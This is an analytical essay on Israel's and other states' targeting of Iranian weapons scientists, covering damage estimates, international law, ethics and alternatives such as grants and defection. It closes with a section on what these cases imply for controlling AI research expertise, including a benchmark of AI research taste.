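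An Israeli security source told CNN that the list of targets covered scientists, libraries, archives and laboratories, and "also the ranks that could replace them". The strikes fit this description. The Jerusalem Post reported that satellite images analyzed by the Institute for Science and International Security showed heavy damage at Malek Ashtar University, where several of the dead scientists had taught or studied. A strike on March 10 also hit Imam Hossein University, which belongs to the Revolutionary Guards. The institute identified at least seven targets with known or likely links to weaponization, but found little new damage to the enrichment plants.

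No reliable total exists for scientists killed in 2026. Garner says the two campaigns killed "dozens" but does not list the dead. Some claims are too weak to count. Iranian state television blamed the Mossad for the death of Ali Ehsanian, an Iranian AI researcher who died in Nice in June, but the circumstances of his death were not public when *Mystery surrounds the death in France of Iran's 'AI pionener'* (Ben Ari, 2026) reported the accusation.

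The heaviest fighting ended with a truce on April 7. The two governments signed a memorandum in June that was supposed to end the war, and RFE/RL's *US, Iran Agree To Halt Attacks, Resume Negotiations, Officials Say* reported another agreement to stop attacks later that month, but neither agreement lasted. Salem's *US and Iran are quietly negotiating as Middle East remains on edge* (2026) reported that diplomats were talking in November, but on December 1 President Trump said the United States no longer needed a deal (Ya Libnan's *Live Updates* (2026)). In early December, ABC News' *Iran live updates* (2026) described stalled talks, strikes that continued at a lower intensity, and an American naval blockade.

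### Estimates of the damage

Before June 2025, US intelligence agencies estimated that Iran could produce the uranium for a bomb and build one in about three to six months. After the June strikes, they lengthened the estimate to about nine months to a year. In early May 2026, after two months of the second war, the estimate was unchanged. These figures come from unnamed sources cited in *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters story published in the Miami Herald.

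The sources attribute the lack of change partly to the choice of targets, since American forces concentrated on conventional weapons in 2026. Eric Brewer, who used to lead US intelligence assessments of Iran's nuclear program, pointed out that, as far as anyone knew, Iran still had all its nuclear material. This included about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, enough for roughly ten bombs after further enrichment. Most of it is probably in deep tunnels that American bombs cannot reach.

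David Albright, a former inspector who runs the Institute for Science and International Security, thinks the killings did damage that such estimates may miss. He told Reuters that bombs cannot destroy knowledge, but that "know-how certainly can be destroyed". He said Iran could now be much less certain that a bomb would work as intended. He is distinguishing explicit from tacit knowledge, and he is probably right that Iran lost a good deal of tacit knowledge. He did not say how much longer Iran would need to build a bomb.

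Jim Lamson, a former CIA analyst at the Center for Nonproliferation Studies, was more cautious. He told Fox News that Iran would find new scientists but that the experience of those killed would be hard to replace, and that fear might make their successors less willing to work on weapons. His group had identified at least 11 weaponization sites hit since 2024. He still considered the full impact unclear, because deaths and damaged buildings are much easier to observe than their effect on Iran's capabilities.

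Nicole Grajewski, an Iran specialist at Sciences Po in Paris, told CNN that Iran had enough uranium and technical knowledge to build a simple bomb. She thought a rapid effort could succeed within one to two years if the war stopped. Her estimate is longer than the American one, even though she was stressing what Iran could still do. Garner, who generally thinks the killings were very effective, agrees that they affected the crude bomb option least.

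Israel's Atomic Energy Commission gave the most optimistic assessment after the June war, saying that the attacks had set Iran back "many years". CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* reports that CIA director John Ratcliffe shared this view. CSIS thinks the assessment deserves attention because Israel has penetrated Iran's institutions so deeply, but expects that Iran could replace its lost scientists over time.

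Part of the disagreement may be about what counts as a weapon. The Arms Control Association's *Iran’s Nuclear Program After the Strikes* estimates that Iran would need months to build a crude device, but a year or more to build a missile warhead. The American figure of three to six months makes more sense for a crude device, since officials had earlier estimated that weaponization alone would take about a year. "Many years" is more plausible for a reliable missile warhead, or for rebuilding the whole program.

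### How Iran could lose skill without losing time

The unchanged American estimate does not show that the killings failed. If preparing the uranium now takes longer than making the rest of the bomb, Iran can lose a lot of skill before the bomb takes longer to finish.

In early 2025, Iran could have enriched enough uranium for a bomb in about a week, so uranium was not the bottleneck. By the end of June, it had lost its known working enrichment plants and the site at Isfahan that turned uranium into metal. To build a bomb, it would now have to recover its buried uranium without anyone noticing, enrich it further and find somewhere to make it into metal.

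The numbers below are invented, but they fit the American ranges. In this example, work on the uranium and on the other components starts at the same time, and final assembly takes one month.

| Case | Uranium ready (month) | Components ready (month) | Bomb finished (month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, before the war | 0.5 | 4 | 5 |
| Plants bombed, no scientists killed | 9 | 4 | 10 |
| Plants bombed, deaths cost 4 months | 9 | 8 | 10 |
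| Plants bombed, deaths cost 8 months | 9 | 12 | 13 |
| Secret plant, no scientists killed | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Secret plant, deaths cost 4 months | 2 | 8 | 9 |

In this example, bombing the plants gave Iran's remaining designers five months to spare, so a four-month loss does not delay the bomb. An eight-month loss uses up that time and delays the bomb by three months. The American estimate has a range of about three months, so even that delay might not be visible in it.

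The deaths make the most difference if Iran has a secret enrichment plant, in which case they delay the bomb by the full four months. Such a plant is a realistic possibility. After the IAEA lost track of Iran's centrifuge production in 2021, Iran was able to make more machines than it installed at Natanz and Fordow, according to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026).

Albright's point about reliability can also be true without any change in the estimate, because the time to a first bomb differs from the time to a bomb that works. Suppose the first attempt takes ten months, each further attempt takes six, and every attempt has the same chance, p, of working. A working bomb then takes an average of 10 + 6 × (1 − p)/p months. If losing experts cuts p from 80 to 50 percent, the average rises from 11.5 months to 16, but the first attempt still takes ten.

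The American estimate is therefore compatible with a large loss of skill, but it is also compatible with a small one. To determine which occurred, analysts would need to know how the successors are doing, but Iran was still keeping IAEA inspectors out of its most sensitive sites in August 2026, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat* (2026).

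### The count since 1944

Political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, who wrote about scientist targeting for Georgia Tech, were skeptical from the start. Their nearly 100 cases between 1944 and 2025 include every scientist whom a state captured, threatened, injured or killed to keep an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction, so the German physicists of 1945 presumably count as well as the Iranians of 2025.

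At least four states have attacked scientists from nine national nuclear programs. The United States and Israel allegedly carried out the most attacks, and Britain and the Soviet Union carried out others. Since 1950, the attacks have most often targeted scientists working for Egypt, Iran and Iraq. Jordan and Whitlark count ten deaths in Iran's program between 2007 and the 2025 war, while the Institute for Science and International Security counts six. Jordan and Whitlark probably define membership in the program more broadly.

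They conclude that attacks on scientists may delay a program but are unlikely to destroy it, and could make a government want nuclear weapons more. The first conclusion fits the Egyptian and Iraqi cases as well as Iran's. But their article does not compare targeted programs with similar ones that nobody attacked, so the size of any delay remains unknown.

Some evidence from 2026 suggests that Iran now wants the bomb more than before. Sima Shine, a former head of research at the Mossad, said in July that the dominant voices in Iran now called nuclear weapons a necessity, according to Ynet's *There's no single component* (2026). But by then the United States and Israel had bombed Iran in two wars and killed its supreme leader, so the killing of scientists is unlikely to be the main reason.

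### Survivors who might sell what they know

In March 2026, Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association warned that if Iran's government collapsed or the country became very unstable, its scientists might sell their expertise to other states or to armed groups. Western governments had the same concern about Soviet scientists in 1992. CSIS had given a similar warning when the war began, adding that the fighting might scatter nuclear and missile specialists. Davenport thought nuclear terrorism was unlikely for the time being, partly because armed groups would struggle to enrich uranium or turn it into metal.

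So far the Iranian state has survived, with Khamenei's son Mojtaba as supreme leader. It guards its experts closely and has hanged at least two researchers for spying, Vadi and Shahram Amiri. A scientist in a government safe house has little chance to meet a foreign buyer. The danger of scientists selling their expertise abroad would be much greater if the state collapsed, because the guards might leave and the salaries stop. Israel's threats could then increase that danger, since a frightened weapons scientist would have more reason to leave than an unpaid Soviet one did in 1992.

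Knowledge could also move into Iran. Padovan expects Iran to seek more help from Russia or North Korea to make up for the experts it has lost. Vyacheslav Danilenko's work in the 1990s suggests that one experienced foreign adviser might make up for some of them faster than Iran's universities could train replacements. At least three of the 11 dead scientists had earned their doctorates in Russia, so Iran has long had contacts there.

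### Proposals to offer them other work

Two writers proposed in 2026 to apply the post-Soviet model to Iran's surviving experts, but in quite different ways. Agahi, writing in October for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, treats long-term civilian employment as part of nonproliferation policy, as it was in Russia. Garner wants American intelligence to persuade scientists to defect while they are hunted and afraid, and wants sabotage of the program to continue. His proposal resembles the CIA's earlier defection program more than the ISTC.

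Garner calls the post-Soviet programs a "proven template", but the evidence from Russia is weaker than that. The programs there were meant to keep experts from taking their skills abroad, whereas in Iran the United States and Israel mainly want to stop experts from working for their own government.

Civilian jobs alone would not achieve this. Nearly all the senior scientists Israel killed in June 2025 already had university jobs, and did weapons research alongside them or had done so in the past. A program for Iran would need a way to check that its members had stopped weapons research, and the ISTC never had the right to check this, even in Russia.

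A program to redirect Iran's weapons scientists would also need the Iranian government's consent. Russia and Libya agreed to such programs when they wanted money or better relations with the West. Iran might agree as part of a wider settlement, perhaps in exchange for sanctions relief, but no such settlement was close in December 2026. Without consent, scientists could only defect, and they know that Iran executed Shahram Amiri after he returned from the United States. Money is a smaller problem, because supporting 100 scientists at $100,000 a year each would cost $10 million a year, far less than a few days of war.

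For either proposal to work, scientists would have to believe that leaving weapons work made them safe. Israel's 2025 warnings implied this by threatening people who worked on nuclear weapons. Its 2026 campaign made the promise less believable. If Israel also targets people who might replace the experts, a young nuclear engineer who has never worked on a weapon cannot protect himself by staying out of the program.

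## The legal and moral case for and against each method

Whether a government may lawfully kill a foreign weapons scientist depends mainly on whether the two countries are at war. In peacetime, such a killing is almost always illegal. In war, a government may attack members of the enemy's armed forces at any time, but lawyers disagree about civilian scientists. The moral arguments depend more on what the scientist has done and what the killing would prevent than on whether there is a war. Paying, questioning and detaining scientists are easier to defend, though each has its own problems.

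### Killing in peacetime

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a human rights treaty, forbids states to take anyone's life arbitrarily. A killing is not arbitrary if it is strictly necessary to protect someone from an imminent threat to life. Henning Büttner, in Völkerrechtsblog's *One man’s martyr is another man’s malignant nuclear missile designer*, applied this rule to the death of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh in 2020, assuming that a foreign state killed him. Even if Fakhrizadeh was leading a program to build a nuclear warhead, nothing indicated that the warhead was nearly finished, so Büttner thought the killing was probably arbitrary.

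A state could reply that the treaty protects only people under its own jurisdiction. The European Court of Human Rights has often read "jurisdiction" narrowly in a similar treaty, and on that reading, killing someone with a remote-controlled gun would not bring the victim under the attacking state's jurisdiction. A British court took a broader view and called killing "the ultimate exercise of physical control over another human being". The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, considers whether a state's actions have a foreseeable impact on a person's life. The broader view makes more sense, because under the narrow one a state that arrested a scientist abroad would have to respect his right to life, while a state that shot him from a distance would not.

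The UN Charter separately bans the use of force against other states. Some lawyers think killing one person is too small an incident to break this ban. Büttner disagrees in Fakhrizadeh's case, because the attackers apparently meant to force a change in Iran's policy for years to come.

The Charter allows force in self-defense "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers and governments also accept self-defense against an imminent attack. The traditional test for this comes from an Anglo-American dispute over the *Caroline*, a steamboat that British forces destroyed in 1837. It requires a need for self-defense that is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means". Büttner thinks that even if Iran had a finished bomb, using force against it would not meet this test unless Iran was about to attack.

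He also thinks Iran had no right to respond to Fakhrizadeh's death with force. He considers one death not grave enough to count as an armed attack, and international law forbids retaliation for its own sake. A state whose scientist is killed this way may therefore have a good legal complaint but be allowed to pursue it only by peaceful means.

On the day Fakhrizadeh died, Agnès Callamard, then the UN expert on extrajudicial executions, said that a targeted killing abroad and outside armed conflict violates both human rights law and the UN Charter. The Islamic Human Rights Commission, an advocacy group, quoted her in a letter to the UN secretary-general (IHRC (2020)). Michael Kirby, a former Australian judge who co-chaired the International Bar Association's Human Rights Institute, said that if a state was behind the murder, people must condemn it whether or not Fakhrizadeh had worked on nuclear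 weapons (IBAHRI (2020)). Neither statement was a court ruling, and neither speaker knew for certain who was responsible.

### The last chance to act

Some lawyers think the traditional idea of imminence makes no sense for nuclear weapons, because a country may be unable to defend itself after a nuclear strike. Nicholas Tsagourias argues in *Assessing the Legality of Israel’s Action Against Iran Under International Law* (Articles of War, 2025) that a state may act in its "last window of opportunity", even if an attack is not about to happen. He would also consider how much harm the attack could do, how likely it is and whether the enemy has attacked before. Britain, Australia and the United States have accepted versions of this approach.

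Tsagourias concludes that Israel acted lawfully in June 2025. Iranian leaders had called for Israel's destruction, Iran and its allies had attacked it repeatedly, and the head of the IAEA had said in April that Iran was months rather than years from a weapon. The legal scholar Marko Milanovic concluded the opposite within hours of the first strikes. According to the Israel Democracy Institute, he argued that self-defense requires an attack that has begun or is imminent. UN experts also rejected any right of preventive self-defense against alleged proliferation.

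The two sides disagree about what has to be imminent. The last-window argument is strong if an enemy has decided to attack and will soon be impossible to stop. In June 2025 Israel may have had its last good chance to keep Iran from getting a bomb, but US intelligence had judged in March that Iran was not building one. Iran would still have had to decide to build a bomb and then to use it. Tsagourias relies partly on Israel's claim that it had intelligence of a planned attack, and outsiders cannot check that claim. His argument would be even harder to apply to the killings of 2010 to 2012, which came several years after Iran had halted its organized weapons program.

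Israel's main argument is that it did not need a new claim of self-defense because it had already been in an armed conflict with Iran for years. Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs makes this argument in *Operation “Rising Lion”* (2026), and the Israeli military makes it about the 2026 war in *The Legality of Operation Roaring Lion* (2026). Marten Zwanenburg, in Articles of War's *Select IHL Issues Arising from the Israel-Iran Conflict* (2025), doubts that the two countries were already in an armed conflict in June 2025, because they had by then gone more than six months without fighting directly.

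This dispute matters less than it seems for the scientists who died in 2025, since Zwanenburg and many other lawyers think the law of war covers even the first strike of a new conflict. It could matter more for Fakhrizadeh, because if the conflict had already begun by 2020, his killers could claim that the looser rules of war applied to him too.

### Who is a lawful target in war

The law of war binds both sides equally, whoever started the fighting. Just Security's *Expert Q&A* on the 2026 war argues that the United States and Israel broke the UN Charter by attacking Iran, but it judges each strike separately. The principle of distinction allows attacks on combatants and military objects and forbids attacks on civilians. The rule of proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the expected military advantage. Attackers must also take feasible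 precautions to reduce that harm. A 1977 treaty, Additional Protocol I, contains these rules. Iran, Israel and the United States have not joined it, but most of its rules on targeting bind them as customary law.

A civilian loses protection through direct participation in hostilities, and only for as long as that participation lasts. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, held expert meetings on what this means and published its own guidance in 2009. Under the ICRC guidance, an act must pass three tests:

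- Threshold of harm: the act is likely to harm the enemy's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy protected people or objects.
- Direct causation: the act, or a military operation of which it is an integral part, is likely to cause that harm directly.
- Belligerent nexus: the purpose of the act is to cause that harm in support of one side and against the other.

The guidance is not binding, and lawyers disagree most about direct causation. For weapons scientists, the results look roughly like this:

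| Test | Uniformed scientist | Civilian weapon designer | Professor who trains students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold of harm | Not needed | Probably met | Doubtful |
| Direct causation | Not needed | Disputed | Not met |
| Belligerent nexus | Not needed | Met if the work is for a weapon | Usually not met |
| Lawful target? | Yes, at any time | No under the ICRC guidance, possibly under the American approach | No |

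A scientist who belongs to the armed forces is a lawful target even when asleep or doing unrelated work, unless he has surrendered, is a prisoner, or is too badly hurt to fight. Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says some of the people Israel killed were military scientists in Iran's regular army or its emergency command. In June and July 2025, outside lawyers found no confirmation that any of the dead scientists had been in the armed forces. The Israeli ministry says the scientists at SPND, the Iranian defense ministry's research organization, were lawful targets because they took a direct part in hostilities. It would not need this argument if they had been soldiers.

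### The civilian weapon designer

Michael Schmitt's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (Articles of War, 2025) applies the tests to nuclear scientists in the most detail. Schmitt teaches at the US military academy at West Point, whose Lieber Institute publishes Articles of War, and he took part in the ICRC's meetings. He thinks work on a nuclear weapon easily passes the threshold of harm, because an enemy would have to plan around the weapon even if nobody used it. Belligerent nexus depends on the purpose of the work. Research for a bomb meets this test even if the government forces the scientist to do it, but general research that turns out to be useful for a bomb does not. A scientist who has no idea what the work is for keeps his protection from attack.

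The main legal obstacle to treating weapons scientists as lawful targets is the requirement of direct causation. The ICRC holds that the harm must follow in a single causal step, and it classes weapon design and production as part of the general war effort. A looser test would let armies shoot munitions workers on their way to the factory, which all the experts the ICRC consulted agreed was unlawful.

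Experts disagreed about whether soldiers could attack people who assemble roadside bombs. Schmitt and others with military experience thought they could, even away from the workshop, because insurgents often used the bombs nearby and soon after assembly. At a 2006 meeting, another expert objected that this would make it hard to protect a factory worker who makes weapons and goes home every evening (ICRC 2006).

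Nuclear weapons experts also came up in 2006. According to Zwanenburg, several participants in the discussion said there had been a consensus since the Second World War that such experts did not participate directly in hostilities, however valuable their work was. One participant doubted whether this could hold in extreme cases, such as the scientists who built the first atomic bombs. The ICRC mentioned these doubts in a footnote to its guidance, which lawyers often cited after the strikes of June 2025.

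Israel's argument closely follows the wording of that footnote. The ICRC describes a civilian whose expertise is of "very exceptional and potentially decisive value for the outcome of an armed conflict". The Israeli ministry says the SPND scientists had "exceptional, necessary expertise" and were working toward "a pivotal effect on the outcome" of the conflict with Iran. The argument also relies on Israel's claim that the conflict had lasted for years, because a bomb that Iran had not yet decided to build could hardly have determined the outcome of a 12-day war.

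American lawyers have long taken a broader view of who is a lawful target. In 1989 Hays Parks, a US Army lawyer, proposed as a rule of thumb that a civilian may be a target if his government excuses him from military service because his civilian job is worth more to the war. His main example was a scientist in a key position in a vital weapons program. Schmitt would similarly ask how critical a person's work is to the use of force. Tsagourias thinks scientists who are building a nuclear weapon can be targets because their expertise is hard to replace.

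In *Beyond the Reactor* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2025), Aaron Dumont and Kai Budelmann call the American position a minority view and conclude that deliberately killing civilian scientists is a war crime. Zwanenburg also thinks that the June killings broke the law, and that no individual scientist today matters as much as Robert Oppenheimer did in the 1940s. Schmitt leans toward thinking the killings were lawful but says he lacks the facts to be sure.

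The case for protection seems stronger on the public evidence. Schmitt's argument about roadside bombs relied on the work being close to an attack in time and place, and designing a nuclear weapon is usually close in neither. His case against the scientists therefore depends mainly on their importance. Importance is a poor test for a soldier or pilot, and it could also expose the designers of missiles, radar or encryption to attack. Still, if Israel had solid intelligence that particular people were assembling a bomb for early use, the exception in the footnote would be much more persuasive.

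Even then, Israel would have to show that each scientist was taking part in hostilities at the time. Many of the dead had worked on the Amad Plan, but that work ended in 2003 and did not make them lawful targets in 2025. Lawyers disagree about how long participation lasts when someone does the same kind of work every day. Under the ICRC's guidance, civilians lose protection only during specific hostile acts, not continuously because of their past record.

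### The professor and the possible successor

Teaching nuclear physics to someone who later designs a weapon is not direct participation in hostilities. Under the ICRC's guidance, preparing or enabling someone else to take part is not enough. A professor might know that some of his students will join a weapons program, but they would still have to choose to join and then do the work. Schmitt also distinguishes members of a weapons program from people whose general research is useful to it. Most of the senior scientists who died in June 2025 held university posts, but only their weapons work could have made them lawful targets.

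The legal case for killing is weakest when people are targeted because they might replace a dead scientist. An Israeli security source told CNN in 2026 that the target list included such people. Just Security's experts conclude that a future political leader becomes a lawful target only after joining the armed forces or taking a direct part in the fighting. The same reasoning should protect a young physicist who has the right training but has never worked on a weapon.

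### Iran's position and the UN's

Iran's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the scientists and lecturers were civilians and that killing them was a war crime and an act of state terrorism. It makes almost the same complaint about the generals killed away from the fighting. That complaint is weak because members of the armed forces are lawful targets at home as well as at the front. The claim about the scientists has much more outside support.

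In June 2025 the UN's Fact-Finding Mission on Iran and Mai Sato, the UN special rapporteur on the country, said the killing of scientists appeared to violate the principle of distinction. A later report by Sato called the deaths of 14 nuclear scientists "unlawful killing", according to Iran International. By contrast, Steven R. David, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, told reporters that the scientists "were working to eliminate Israel" and so were legitimate targets, according to Asianet Newsable.

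### Strikes on homes

If a scientist is a protected civilian, deliberately bombing him at home is illegal no matter how few of his neighbors die. If he is a lawful target, his family and neighbors are still civilians, and the attacker must weigh their expected deaths against the military advantage of killing him.

The expected civilian deaths must sometimes have been considerable, since an attacker who bombs an apartment building at night should expect families to be asleep in it. Iran's foreign ministry reports that Mostafa Sadati Armaki, a lecturer at Shahid Beheshti University, died on June 14 with his wife, three children and parents-in-law. The law sets no maximum number of civilian deaths. Just Security's experts explain that a more valuable target can justify more incidental harm, and that lawyers judge the decision by what the attacker could reasonably have known beforehand.

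Israel's Ministry of Foreign Affairs says the army took all feasible precautions, such as bombing weapons factories at night, when fewer civilians were likely to be nearby. At a scientist's home, more civilians are likely to be nearby at night. Israel also warned civilians before some attacks. The law does not require a warning when surprise is essential, as it obviously was when the target was a person who could flee. The more serious question is whether Israel could have used a smaller weapon or struck somewhere else.

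The experts at the ICRC's 2006 meeting discussed a similar choice. One said that if an army knew which garage a bomb maker was using, it could attack the garage and had no reason to follow him home. Another replied that if the garage stood among houses, attacking the man elsewhere might be safer for civilians. Israel could have bombed SPND's offices during working hours, with the building as the target. Dumont and Budelmann accept that an attack on a military target may lawfully kill civilian scientists if it is proportionate and the attacker takes precautions. But Israel would then have been less likely to kill all the scientists at once.

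Public evidence is not enough to determine whether each strike on a home was proportionate. That depends largely on how much each scientist's death delayed a bomb, which even US intelligence may not know. Israel could justify the deaths of several children much more easily if their father was irreplaceable than if a colleague took over his work within two months.

### Whether building a weapon makes someone liable

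In the ethics of war, a person is liable to be killed if killing him would not wrong him, usually because he is responsible for an unjust threat that his death would help prevent. Soldiers are the standard example, but many philosophers think civilians who make weapons have less protection than other civilians. In *Assassination*, Tamar Meisels (2014) weighs this view against the moral objections to assassination and concludes that weapons scientists may in some cases be liable to direct attack.

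A designer contributes far more to a weapon than most factory workers do, and usually understands its purpose much better. But a shell from a munitions factory will probably reach the front, while a nuclear weapon may serve only as a deterrent. Meisels's conclusion is therefore most convincing when a scientist knowingly helps a government that intends to use the weapon for aggression, and less convincing when the government has not decided to build one.

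A scientist's reasons matter morally even where they make no legal difference. Schmitt thinks a coerced scientist can still be a direct participant in hostilities, but someone who works on a bomb because the police have threatened his family is much less morally responsible for it. Many of the refugees at Los Alamos joined the Manhattan Project because they feared a German bomb, and most people would say that Germany would have wronged them by killing them.

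Critics of targeted killing also worry about mistakes. Blum and Heymann (2010), in *Law and Policy of Targeted Killing*, point out that armies kill enemy soldiers because they are dangerous, without judging their guilt, and can recognize them by their uniforms. It is much harder to establish who a suspected terrorist is and what he has done. Scientists pose a similar problem because a weapon designer may look just like his colleagues in a physics department. Even if each identification is 95 percent reliable and the errors are independent, a list of ten scientists has about a 40 percent chance of including at least one wrong person.

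Gross (2006), in *Assassination and Targeted Killing*, argues that killing a named noncombatant without due process is murder. He has suggested that a government first get a judge's approval or try the person in absentia. Meisels replied that neither would be easy to do consistently. A secret court would usually hear only the government's side, but it could still refuse to approve a killing when the evidence showed only that someone had studied a suspect subject or worked for a suspect university.

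To be justified, a killing also has to do some good. If a deputy can take over at once, the scientist's death prevents nothing, however much he was to blame for the program. The argument for killing is therefore strongest for the few people with rare tacit knowledge, which is also why Tsagourias emphasizes that they are hard to replace. But if a government then has to kill their successors, the first scientists were replaceable. The successors are usually less to blame, and each further death is likely to achieve less.

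Finally, a government should ask whether it would accept the same rule from its enemies. According to the IHRC letter, John Brennan, a former CIA director, warned after Fakhrizadeh's death that such attacks would encourage more governments to kill foreign officials. If Israel may kill Iranian weapons designers in a war, Iran may claim the right to kill Israeli and American ones. A defender of the killings could answer that only Iran's scientists were helping to create an unjust threat, but Iran's government would say the same about Israel's. The law of war avoids this dispute by applying the same rules to both sides. It is hard to see how a rule could protect anyone if each government decided for itself whose scientists were contributing to an unjust threat.

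### Paying scientists

Grants raised none of these problems, because everyone involved had to agree. Russia had to approve every ISTC project and was free to leave the organization, as it eventually did. The scientists' consent was less certain, since a physicist who had gone unpaid for months could hardly refuse a grant. But the ISTC had not caused his poverty, and its offer left him better off without requiring him to give anything up. Travel restrictions are harder to justify, because they can keep someone from better work abroad for years. Human rights law lets governments limit the right to leave a country for national security, but a government that does so should at least pay the person properly.

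A more serious charge is that donors were subsidizing active weapons institutes, since some recipients still worked on weapons. A grant that pays half of a designer's salary makes it easier for an institute to keep him for weapons work the rest of the time.

This objection is strongest for biological and chemical weapons, which treaties ban outright. Russia's nuclear weapons have a different legal status because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognizes Russia as a nuclear-weapon state. Congress drew a similar line when it limited the Energy Department's program. Donors could reasonably pay a Russian bomb designer to stay in Russia if they were open about what else the money might support.

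### Questioning and detaining them

Iraq's government had a legal duty to let inspectors interview its scientists, but the scientists risked punishment if they said the wrong thing. Hans Blix was therefore right to rule out taking any of them abroad against their will. Inspectors also owed it to them to interpret a refusal fairly, since even an innocent scientist had good reason to be afraid.

Interviews are even harder to defend if they help someone choose whom to kill. Nobody has proved Iran's charge that the IAEA exposed its scientists to this danger, but a scientist who believed it would have had good reason to avoid inspectors. An agency that asks scientists to talk should therefore keep their names and statements from intelligence services that might use them to plan killings.

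A scientist's decision to defect is also hard to call voluntary if the alternative is death, and Kevin Chalker said he told Iranian scientists that it was. If someone else had already decided to kill them, he was giving them a useful warning and a chance to live that a surprise attack would not. But if American officials were also helping Israel find those who refused, the offer was closer to a threat.

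The law also restricted the American detention of Iraqi scientists after the 2003 invasion. Under the Fourth Geneva Convention, an occupying power may intern civilians only for imperative reasons of security and must not coerce them for information. Detaining a specialist who was likely to help insurgents make chemical weapons might have met that condition. Wanting more answers from scientists was not a sufficient reason to detain them, especially if they had already told the truth. Even so, the United States could release people it had wrongly detained, which is a strong reason to prefer detention to killing wherever a government has that choice.

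## What the record implies for controlling AI expertise

Governments that want to hold back a rival's AI have mostly restricted sales of the chips it runs on, much as nonproliferation concentrates on uranium. Some researchers argue that stopping dangerous AI would also require controlling what experts work on. The record of weapons scientists gives this idea limited support. Egypt's rocket program depended on a few dozen Germans at most, and lost them when it stopped paying reliably and they had somewhere else to go. The leading AI companies have thousands of researchers and pay them extremely well, and AI systems now do part of the research.

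### How AI researchers differ from weapons scientists

Probably only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable AI, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI is a nonprofit that wants governments to halt work toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) says that the low figure counts technical staff at the leading companies. Counting every software engineer and chip company employee would give tens of millions.

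Even the low figure is far higher than any in the nuclear cases. The United States had about 50 to 70 good weapon designers in the late 1980s, and Iran may have had fewer than 40 experts in weaponization. The counts are not quite comparable, because the AI figure includes anyone who could contribute, while the weapons figures cover only a small elite. The number of people who can plan a very large training run and tell early that it is going wrong is probably much smaller, but nobody seems to have counted them.

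AI research is also far more open than weapons research. Anyone can read the papers behind the basic methods, and Scher thinks a group relying on open-source work might be only several months behind the leading companies. Those companies keep their newest methods secret, but the secrets are often small pieces of knowledge that are hard to protect.

Some AI skill is still tacit. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and researchers learn which to trust partly by running the large ones. American bomb designers learned similar judgment from nuclear tests. Few organizations have the test site or the very large number of chips that newcomers to these fields need for practice.

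It is unclear how long a company would need to replace a leading AI researcher, but the careers of researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek suggest that a country can train its own. In 2025 Amy Zegart and Emerson Johnston of Stanford's Hoover Institution traced about 200 researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers and found that more than half had never left China to study or work. Limits on movement between countries would not have kept those people from gaining their expertise.

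Soviet and Iranian weapons scientists worked for the state, while most leading AI researchers work for private companies. The Wall Street Journal reported that stock-based pay at OpenAI averaged about $1.5 million per employee in 2025, across a staff of roughly 4,000. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that year that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. An ISTC grant could influence a Russian physicist because it relieved hardship, but someone earning an AI company's pay would need other reasons to leave.

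AI researchers change employers easily, at least within one country, but they seem to change countries less often. In 2025, the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, found that 87 of 100 leading Chinese researchers who had been working in the United States in 2019 were still at American universities or companies.

The ISTC only had to keep knowledge from reaching other countries, but MIRI wants AI researchers everywhere to stop the work itself, which is much harder to achieve with money.

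### What changes when AI does the research

Removing an expert can slow a program because another person needs years to acquire the same tacit knowledge. If an AI model had the same skill, that skill would be stored in its weights, the numbers that training produces, and anyone with access could copy them. A lab could then replace a lost researcher by running another copy of the model, if it had enough chips.

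Scher describes the change in similar terms. Most AI research today needs both human experts and computing power, but it would need only computing power once AI systems could do the experts' work. A secret project would then need fewer recruits, and fewer people might reveal it. Copies of a model are also harder to detect than people, especially if the model is small enough to run on a consumer's computer. But governments can monitor AI systems closely without raising most of the legal and moral objections to monitoring people.

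Part of this change has already happened. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026), an issue of Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark's newsletter, reported in May that the vast majority of people Clark met at leading labs now wrote code entirely through AI. But research also requires deciding which experiments to run and what to conclude from them. This ability, which AI researchers call taste, is the closest thing in their field to the judgment of weapon designers.

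*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured part of this ability in October. On each of eight research tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, the AI model being tested proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A separate AI agent, the same one in every run, wrote the code and ran the experiments. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on one H100, a widely used Nvidia AI chip. Twenty-four human experts, at least two per task, also proposed experiments under the same conditions, and the best human attempt served as the standard.

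The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time as the best expert, so a result that took the expert 40 hours on the chip would take the model about 17 on average. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the size of the advantage is uncertain. An average attempt cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with a human. The efficiency of the leading models had doubled about every three months since December 2025, while the quality of their final results had doubled only about every 15 months since 2023.

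The tasks were easier to automate than much of the work at a leading lab because each had a fixed problem and a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, two older models became roughly half as efficient, although with so few tasks this could be chance. The models were also worse than the best experts at telling a real improvement from random variation.

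None of the 540 AI submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a component new to the literature. Nor did any of the human submissions, 92 percent of which followed a known recipe or combined known parts. The lack of invention therefore doesn't distinguish the models from these experts, and may have more to do with what people can do in 40 hours on one chip.

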